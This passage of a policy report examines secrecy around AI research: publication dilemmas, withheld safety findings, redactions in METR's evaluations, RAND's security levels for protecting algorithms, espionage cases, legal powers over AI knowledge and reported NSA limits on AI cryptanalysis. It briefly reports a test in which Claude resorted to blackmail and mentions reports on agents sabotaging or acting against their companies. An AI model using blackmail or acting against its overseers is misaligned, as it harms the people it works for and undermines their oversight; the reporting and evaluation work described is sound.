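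Giving every group a veto would cause the opposite problem, with harmless papers being blocked. If each of the ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper dangerous, at least one will block it 65% of the time. Voting also requires groups to tell each other what they have found. Rivals are reluctant to do this, and it spreads the method.

The curse applies to groups that want to do the right thing, and rivalry gives them further reasons to publish. The first to publish gets the credit, so a group that waits may lose both the credit and the researchers who wanted it. Joliot's team worried about this in 1939. A group may also publish a result it agrees is dangerous because it expects another group to do so within weeks.

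Among companies, rivalry often encourages secrecy instead, as the GPT-4 report shows. This secrecy is more stable than a norm because each company benefits from keeping its own work secret, whatever the others do. But companies hide what is commercially valuable, which may not be what is dangerous. A company that is behind may publish a powerful method to attract users and staff, and the leader may hide a harmless comparison that makes its product look bad.

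### Safety research that stays inside

Former researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had withheld AI research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work was also unpublished.

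Some findings go unpublished because writing a paper takes time that a team could spend on the next experiment, and a small improvement may not be worth the trouble. Others are withheld because they describe ways to defeat a model's safeguards, which attackers could use. A company may also fear bad publicity, since looking for problems and publishing them can make it look worse than a company that never checks. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test, many news stories treated it as a scandal about Claude, though models from other companies did similar things in later tests.

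When safety work isn't published, other developers have to repeat it or do without. Companies could share it privately with each other to avoid giving it to attackers. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement for members to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the members must share or what happens if they don't.

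Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that companies sharing information privately can replace publication. Legal and social barriers make it hard to give competitors detailed information, and people who have tried to set up a programme for sharing evidence between companies found it very difficult. Researchers therefore learn from rival companies' papers and public risk reports, but these rarely contain enough detail for another company to reproduce the work.

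Publication also lets scientists with no financial interest in faster progress take part. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks they might balance safety and speed differently. They could also judge whether evaluators, including METR, had done a good job. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. For example, when METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it described its methodology but didn't release its prompts or code.

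### What evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals.

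The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would make leaks less likely but would also make it harder for one team to compare the companies. Another of Reuters' sources said that the information a company most wants to protect is sometimes what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

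Stan (2026) summarises the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms still learning how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts.

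Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information", or could help malicious actors. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access to its information and has them share evidence and conclusions about the risks. METR is to publish the results of its own assessments.

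Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November report on AI-accelerated research at the company, which made the report a difficult test of this approach. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and state whether they depended on the redacted material. The report included a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

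Other evaluations have left readers with more to examine. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria, giving readers an independent opinion on whether they were reasonable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acting against those companies' interests. It states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the text points out.

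The subject probably explains much of the difference. An evaluator can often describe how an agent misbehaved without explaining how the company trained it. Evidence about the speed of research consists largely of training results, compute budgets and forecasts for future models, all of which a competitor could learn from. Secrecy therefore conflicts most with oversight when the evidence would show how fast AI is improving itself.

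Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore can't check how METR concluded that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all, and suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

A British parliamentary committee has asked for the information missing from METR's report on AI research and development at Anthropic. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to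 assess.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a good reason for not publishing something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would read it in confidence. He added that Anthropic's explanation reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for the unredacted report by 11 December.

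## How can a company keep its algorithms secret, and at what cost?

A company that publishes nothing can still lose control of its methods through theft, careless talk or staff who leave. It can prevent many of these leaks cheaply, but keeping secrets from a determined government would change how its researchers work, travel and talk to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each degree of protection would require.

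Their evidence comes from a search of the literature and from 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The other ten contributed separately. The experts judged whether attackers of different strengths could use each way of stealing an insight, and whether the defences would work. The researchers turned these judgements into scores and compared them to find defences that were too weak or stricter than necessary. Only one of the 20 experts had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the results are better evidence of what security specialists fear than of how much their precautions would slow research.

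### What makes an insight hard to protect?

Four properties affect how easily an insight leaks: its size, the number of people who need access to it, the medium that holds it and how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. Two more affect its value to a thief: how well it works on other models and chips (transferability) and how long it stays useful before others discover or surpass it (shelf life).

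These properties differ greatly between a short idea and a large piece of engineering. The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, for example, can be described in one sentence. DeepSeek published it, but the table shows how it would compare with a complete training pipeline if the company had tried to keep it secret.

| Property | GRPO, if secret | A complete training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Anyone can memorise it | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
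| People with access | A small team could develop it | Many engineers and technical staff need parts of it |
| Medium | Memory, conversation, a few lines of code | Code, settings, documents and staff experience |
| Visible from outside | Hardly at all | Partly, since a model's speed and answers give clues to its design |
| Transferability | High | Lower, because it is built around one company's equipment |
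| Shelf life | Until someone else thinks of it | A stolen copy goes out of date as the company improves the original |

A whole pipeline is harder to steal than a short idea, but more people handle it and a thief has more places to look for it. Fewer people know the short idea, though any of them could reveal it in a minute.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend a separate set of defences for each type of insight, because one insight usually exists in several forms. Restricting access to the code for GRPO would not stop an engineer from explaining the algorithm at a party. Insights are harder to protect than model weights. A company can keep the weights file only on its servers, but researchers need to use insights on their own computers, discuss them in meetings and remember them.

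### How methods get out

The RAND study lists 44 ways to steal an insight, of which 38 come from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights. Five of the six new ones involve people: talking to employees, learning from former employees, or watching and listening to staff at work. The experts were most worried about these. Security software won't prevent an employee from saying too much at a conference, which can do as much damage as spying.

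The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Suppliers are another risk, because AI developers rely on a lot of outside software. Tampering with hardware is much harder for an attacker with few resources.

A company's own AI tools can also leak secrets without anyone intending it. If an internal assistant can read all the company's code, it may include a secret method in its answer to an employee who isn't supposed to know it.

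### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define each level by the attacker it should stop. They make the levels cumulative and assume at each one that the company also protects its weights.

| Level | Attacker | Main additions | Cost to the company's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Secure log-ins, encryption, detection of break-ins | Very little |
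| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing by need, staff training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Little |
| 3 | Ten professionals with months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, staff screening, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research | Noticeably slower sharing and less flexible work |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Separate encryption for each compartment, isolated networks, shielded rooms, searches at the exit | Travel needs approval, remote work only from approved sites, staff must report relationships and submit publications for review |
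| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's help | Physically separate facilities and suppliers, government-style vetting | No remote work on secret methods, tight travel limits, possibly living on site |

Most companies with valuable methods should want the first two levels anyway. Level 3 is harder, but defence contractors and other security-conscious firms already work roughly this way.

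The biggest change comes at level 4, where security starts to restrict employees' private lives. The company also has to stop staff who work on sensitive methods from using outside AI coding assistants that run in the cloud. A frontier developer could give them its own model instead, but a smaller company might lose a lot of productivity.

Even level 5 doesn't guarantee secrecy, since RAND defines it as the level at which a company could "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The company would limit access to certain insights to people vetted by a single country and would not routinely share them with foreign staff. A company that recruits worldwide would have to move some researchers to other work or lose them.

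The two highest levels also take years to prepare, because the company has to build facilities, vet staff and check suppliers. It may need the government's help with all three. A company that waits until it has nearly built AGI will probably be too late. However, a company doesn't have to protect everything at the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

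### Compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person sees only the part they need for their work. It is RAND's central principle because a company can't keep its insights in one safe place, but it can limit how much a thief learns from any one employee, account or laptop, and how many people know the whole recipe.

Suppose that everyone who knows a method has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it each year. If n people know it, the chance of at least one leak is

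1 − 0.999^n

This is 63% for 1,000 people but about 5% for 50. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a similar difference in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that thousands of people at AI companies had access to the most important secrets, while probably only dozens at a company needed the main details of any one breakthrough. A smaller group would help less than the formula suggests, because a spy can concentrate on the 50 people who know the secret.

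The RAND study follows one request through an imaginary company to show how compartments work. One team has a training recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr Chen, who selects training data for another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, the company encrypts and records its messages, but any employee can still open the recipe. At level 2, Dr Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary that answers her question. At level 3, someone with access to the recipe writes the summary and sends it through a monitored channel, and the system raises an alert because these two teams have never exchanged information.

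At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer, and Dr Chen's copy carries a unique mark so that the company can trace a leak. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. She asks through an administrator, and a security officer reviews the summary she will receive before two people hand it over on a physical storage device. A thief with complete access to her team's computers would learn nothing about the other team's methods beyond that summary.

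Dr Chen gets her answer more slowly at each successive level. From level 2 upwards she also can't browse the recipe and notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about. This could be a large loss in AI, because much of the difficulty lies in combining methods, as the K2 team found. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that confining people to one compartment is particularly hard in AI research, which often needs someone to combine ideas from several areas.

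### What has changed since 2024?

In his essays, Aschenbrenner called for AI companies to be locked down. He complained that they had almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that people discussed secrets at parties. He predicted that without better security, American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought the secrets could be as valuable as having 10 to 100 times more compute.

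That period is over, and the public evidence doesn't show whether such a leak happened. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, but published methods, distillation and their own research could explain much of that. Aschenbrenner expected a few American companies to pull far ahead if they kept their secrets, and he probably underestimated how much others could work out for themselves.

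Companies have improved their security since then, though outsiders can't easily tell by how much. AI Frontiers reports that in 2025 Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2", the second of the five levels in RAND's earlier framework for securing model weights. This is Google's own description, and it doesn't cover the additional measures needed to protect algorithmic insights.

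AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through it, so a large training pipeline gets less protection from its size than it used to.

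OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain the weights or critical details of its models. One of AsiaOne's sources said that in August a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies are also recruiting from American intelligence agencies, reportedly including the CIA in OpenAI's case.

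### Known breaches

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. In 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Google engineer accused of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account. The list of known cases is probably incomplete, because a company may never notice a successful theft.

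In October 2026 OpenAI said it had found a recording device hidden in one of its offices. Federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials described this as an attempt to capture sensitive discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

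According to a court filing cited by AsiaOne, Alfozan also used an AI tool, meant for employees, to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If that is true, the case involved two of the risks in the RAND study, eavesdropping and internal AI tools. But it isn't clear that anyone was after algorithms, and the criminal complaint doesn't say what Alfozan wanted to do with any recordings.

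A magistrate judge agreed in November to release Alfozan on $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion claiming that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors objected that the defence wrongly assumed the investigation was over. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they were still trying to return him to custody on 3 December.

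The case also suggests a gap in RAND's levels. Level 3 is supposed to stop disloyal employees, but the ban on outside electronics in sensitive rooms starts only at level 4. OpenAI says the device had been in place for only a few days when it was found, so regular checks may be a cheaper defence than a ban.

### Staff who leave

A company can cancel a departing researcher's passwords, but the researcher still remembers the methods. If 50 people know a method and a fifth of those remaining leave each year, about 24 will have left after three years. Confidentiality agreements may discourage them from talking, but proving where a new employer got an idea is hard.

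Aschenbrenner answers this objection by pointing to quantitative trading firms. People told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out such a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. This shows that a company can protect a secret even if it is quick to explain, but the law helps trading firms more than it helps AI companies in California. Trading firms often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for a time, while California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most non-compete agreements.

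Turnover does less harm when a method will soon be obsolete, because few people may have left by then. But protecting such a method is also less valuable. If rivals would discover it independently within six months, even perfect security can't preserve the advantage for longer. The strictest measures therefore make most sense for an unusual breakthrough, or for a company that expects to keep producing valuable secrets.

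### Slower research

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such close competition, AsiaOne reports. *Situational Awareness* describes this as a collective action problem in which each company fears losing to domestic rivals if security slows it by 10%, but the country would be better off if they all accepted the delay and kept their methods from foreign competitors.

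If methods normally become 3.5 times as efficient each year and security slows that progress by a tenth, the yearly gain falls to 3.5^0.9, or about 3.1-fold. After two years, the company's methods are 22% less efficient than those of a rival without such security. The company could lose customers as a result, but this is a small loss for the country if the alternative is that foreign competitors get every improvement immediately.

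However, the 10% figure is only an example, and levels 4 and 5 might slow research much more. The argument also assumes that foreign competitors would otherwise steal nearly everything and couldn't discover much on their own. Aschenbrenner's other argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. He expects the government to demand strict security eventually, and thinks that a company that prepares gradually will lose less time than one that must change everything at once.

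The RAND experts mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they too disagreed about whether the protection was worth it for a particular company. Some traditional cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of measures such as shielded rooms, which experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered essential against foreign states.

AI Frontiers argues that level 5 would be too expensive for any single company, and that strict security could put off researchers who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture. Companies also have little incentive to pay for improvements that help everyone, such as fixes for flaws in widely used open-source software. AI Frontiers therefore calls for the government to share intelligence about threats and help companies test their defences.

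### Less outside scrutiny

Secrecy also hides the most capable systems from people who might notice that they are dangerous, often for months before release. Compartmentalizing information can make the problem worse inside the company, because fewer employees know enough to see the whole risk. RAND includes whistleblower protection at level 2, but level 4 adds monitoring of staff communications and reviews of what staff publish, which may make it harder for employees to raise safety concerns.

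Companies can tighten security without reducing oversight. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues in Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) that AI companies handle technology important to defence without the security or oversight expected of defence contractors. AI Frontiers proposes that the US government require companies to tell it about their most capable internal systems and their security plans, and that CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluate models earlier in development. Officials could then learn about these systems while the companies keep their methods unpublished.

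Such inspections would still conflict with the strictest security. An evaluator may need to compare a model's training data, training methods and test results to judge how dangerous it is, but a level 5 company might keep each of these in a separate compartment. The company would have to make an exception for the evaluator, who would then know more of its secrets than almost any of its researchers.

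## What powers do governments have over AI knowledge?

The US government has strong powers over AI methods that their owners want to keep secret, but weak ones over methods that their owners want to publish. Suppose an American company discovers a training method as short as GRPO. The main laws would apply like this:

| Law | If the company keeps the method secret | If the company publishes it |
|---|---|---|
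| Export controls | The government can require a licence to share it with foreigners | The controls no longer apply |
| Trade-secret law | Stealing it is a crime, but discovering it independently is legal | No protection |
| Patent secrecy order | Possible only if the company applies for a patent | Too late to be useful |
| Classification | Possible only if the government owns or controls the information | The government can't take it back |

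### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main American controls on civilian goods that also have military uses. The controls also cover "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use a product.

Under US law, a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in California explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague, the conversation counts as an export to China, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to colleagues who are permanent residents of the United States or have asylum there. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), written for American research universities, lists inspecting equipment and talking about it among the ways to release technology. At that time, using knowledge abroad that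 one had gained in the United States also counted as a release. BIS has since dropped that provision, so the deemed-export rule now covers what people show and tell each other better than it covers the skills they take home.

Most technology still needs no licence for most destinations. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that a licence is needed only where another part of the rules requires one, usually because the item is on a control list. That list has long included technology for making advanced chips, but not methods of training language models in general. BIS could add a secret method quickly, because the rules include a temporary category for items not yet on the list. In 2020 it used this category for a narrow kind of software that trained neural networks to analyse geographical images.

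The rule in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology from export controls once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exemption also covers an unpublished algorithm that an author sends to a journal's editors or reviewers, in any country, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

A related exclusion covers fundamental research. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* states that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. LBNL, a US government laboratory in Berkeley, advises its staff that they lose the exclusion if they let a sponsor approve their publications or agree to limit the team to certain nationalities. A company's secret research doesn't qualify because the company doesn't intend to publish it.

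A company might need a licence to explain a listed method to one foreign employee, but not to publish it online for everyone. This exemption makes sense if its purpose is to protect open science, but it lets whoever discovers a dangerous method decide whether to release it.

Two kinds of published material remain under control: some encryption software, and computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS doesn't control a printed book of encryption source code, but the same code in electronic form remains subject to its rules. The government could try to write a similar rule for AI training code, but it would then have to defend the rule in court, where earlier attempts to control published code have gone badly.

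### Research, classification and patents

American policy on university research dates from 1985, when President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the work rather than create a vaguer category of sensitive science.

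NSDD-189 protects a university team that publishes a better training algorithm, but it gives less protection to a frontier developer, whose research is mostly proprietary. It is a presidential directive, so a later president could replace it without congressional approval.

Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had somebody produce it. They could classify a training method developed under a defence contract, but they couldn't simply classify one that Anthropic or Google had developed with its own money.

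Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information on their design and the production of their materials, whoever comes up with it. A private citizen who worked out a bomb design at home would have created restricted information, which is why people call such knowledge "born secret". No equivalent law exists for AI. Congress could pass one, but it would have to define the forbidden knowledge, and translation software and medical research tools use the same parts as language models. A law that covered attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning would make much of computer science secret, and narrowing it to "a design for AGI" would leave the individual parts unrestricted.

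The government can also order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency tells the patent office that publishing an invention would harm national security, and the office withholds the patent and forbids disclosure. The order can apply to private inventions and lasts for up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can claim compensation, but can be imprisoned for two years for breaking the order. Several thousand orders are in force.

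A secrecy order affects only people who apply for patents, and an AI company that wants to keep a method secret has little reason to apply. An order can also come after the method is already public. In January 1987 the US Army obtained an order covering a method that the Israeli cryptographers Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had developed for proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had already presented the work in several countries, and the government withdrew the order within days.

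### Trade secrets and the Ding case

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It covers a training recipe, even one that combines published techniques, as long as the combination isn't generally known. But a rival may use the same method if it discovered the method independently or worked it out from a product it obtained legally.

The best-known AI prosecution involved Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. He took thousands of pages of confidential files on Google's AI technology, and in 2023 founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large models. According to Business Today (2026), prosecutors said Zhisuan's documents indicated plans to copy and improve Google's large-scale computing platform for use in China. Ding had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

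In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, as the Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria later found that the evidence didn't establish this for the period in question, so he set aside the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand.

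On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today puts his fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500.

Neither sum would deter a company that expected to save hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. A prison sentence might deter an engineer, but not one who had already moved to a country that won't extradite them. The legal process was also slow. Ding began copying files in 2022 and was sentenced about four years later, long after rivals could have used anything valuable in them. The files were mostly about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, not a short training method that an employee could have memorised.

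### Can the government stop publication?

In the United States, the main obstacle to stopping a company or researcher from publishing a dangerous method is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Two cases show how much success the government has had in blocking the publication of technical knowledge.

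In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from unclassified documents, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that the article contained restricted information even if each of its sources was public.

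Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that the article alone wouldn't give anybody a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He decided that wrongly ruling for the magazine, which might contribute to nuclear war, would be worse than wrongly ruling for the government, which would restrict speech for a time.

The injunction lasted about six months. While *The Progressive* was appealing, newspapers printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case in September, and the magazine published the article. No appeal court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional.

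*United States v. Progressive* is the closest legal parallel to an AGI design assembled from published papers, because the government objected to the combination of parts rather than the individual parts. But the government had a nuclear weapons law to rely on, and the danger was unusually clear. Someone who combined published papers into a promising AI design would not have broken any similar law, and experts would disagree about whether the design worked, let alone whether it was dangerous.

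The other case concerned an encryption method called Snuffle. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote it in the early 1990s and wanted to publish it as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, because the rules of the time treated encryption software as a weapon. He sued in 1995.

*Bernstein v. United States* depended on whether source code counts as speech. The government argued that code is a tool for making a computer do something. Bernstein replied that programmers also write code to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians do with equations. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed with him and held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 an appeals panel also ruled for him, two to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and no firm deadline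 for deciding, and that applicants had no prompt review by a court.

The full appeal court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules on published encryption code in January 2000, before the rehearing. The case went back to the lower court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it didn't intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though the government can still regulate what code does.

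Some restrictions on AI papers could still be constitutional after these cases. A narrow law with clear standards, short deadlines and quick review by a judge would be more likely to be upheld than the rules that Bernstein challenged. But the law would work only if the information stayed secret during that review, which it didn't in *The Progressive*'s case.

### China's controls on technology and people

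China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including speech recognition and the algorithms that recommend content to individual users. The change came while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok, and it gave the Chinese government a say over whether the app's recommendation algorithm could go to an American buyer.

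The catalogue can therefore apply to a company's unpublished methods when the company sells a business, licenses software or moves its research overseas. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, complied with technology export rules, although Manus had already moved to Singapore.

China also tries to keep people who know the methods from travelling abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, because they might reveal confidential information or be detained. Those who still went had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. According to other reports, DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. The reported instructions were unpublished, so it isn't clear how many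 people they affected.

China's travel limits deal with tacit knowledge more directly than American export controls do, because they can keep a researcher from taking a job in California. But they don't stop companies from publishing papers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi still publish their methods, apparently without government objection, so China's controls have so far restricted sales and travel much more than the publication of research.

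### The NSA and AI-driven cryptography

The most serious American attempt to control technical knowledge since the 1990s concerns what AI discovers, not how to build it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI learned that their unreleased models could find weaknesses in the encryption that protects banking, private messages and much of the internet. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering restrictions on such research.

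According to the report, which appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two people familiar with the matter described three proposals:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography.
- AI companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant discovery about breaking codes.

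The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-driven cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The companies hadn't broken the encryption, but had told officials that they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

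The NSA disputes at least part of this. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency pushed back on the stories on 8 December. But it didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

It isn't clear what law would let the NSA impose these rules. Reuters couldn't determine whether they would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Export controls might cover part of the plan. The control list includes code-breaking tools, and BIS could require licences before a company shared unpublished results with foreign staff. A general duty to show discoveries to the NSA would be harder to justify. Clearances are normally a condition of doing secret work for the government, but the companies made these discoveries while testing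 their own products.

The NSA has tried to influence cryptographers before. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after a public row. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for talks with academics, and in 1981 a study group proposed a voluntary system in which researchers could send their papers to the NSA before publication and were free to refuse any changes it asked for. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage research. Many authors took part, and the NSA objected to few papers.

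The arrangement was weak. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

| | Voluntary review in the 1980s | Reported NSA measures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it affects | Any cryptographer who chooses to take part | Mainly three AI companies and their users |
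| When it applies | After the author has written a paper | Before or during the research |
| What the NSA can ask for | Changes to the paper, or no publication | A pause, clearances and early access to results |
| How easily people can refuse | Easily | Unclear |

The reported measures go further because they would prevent discoveries as well as the publication of papers. They may also be easier to carry out. Hundreds of academics could have ignored the NSA in the 1980s, but very few companies own the strongest models, and those companies need the government's goodwill on many other matters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

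The main objection is that restrictions leave defenders exposed. A mathematical weakness in an encryption method exists whether or not Americans look for it, and someone else may find it first. Anthropic (2026) argued in a joint statement with OpenAI that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attacks. Castro (2026) warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on this research could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself less safe. Democracy Now! (2026) reports in *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research without NSA approval.

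Castro also gives reasons to doubt the NSA as a gatekeeper. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys officials would hold, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. The NSA's influence later weakened an official standard for generating keys, and the standards agency NIST withdrew the algorithm after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked agency documents in 2013. An agency that both breaks codes and protects them may want to keep a weakness for its own use.

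Those who want to restrict the research also have a good argument. Organisations can take years to replace their encryption, and anyone who learns of a weakness in the meantime can use it. A short period of secrecy gives organisations time to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. The two companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. They are withholding how they found the weaknesses but have told everybody to upgrade. This is close to the normal practice of warning defenders first and publishing details later.

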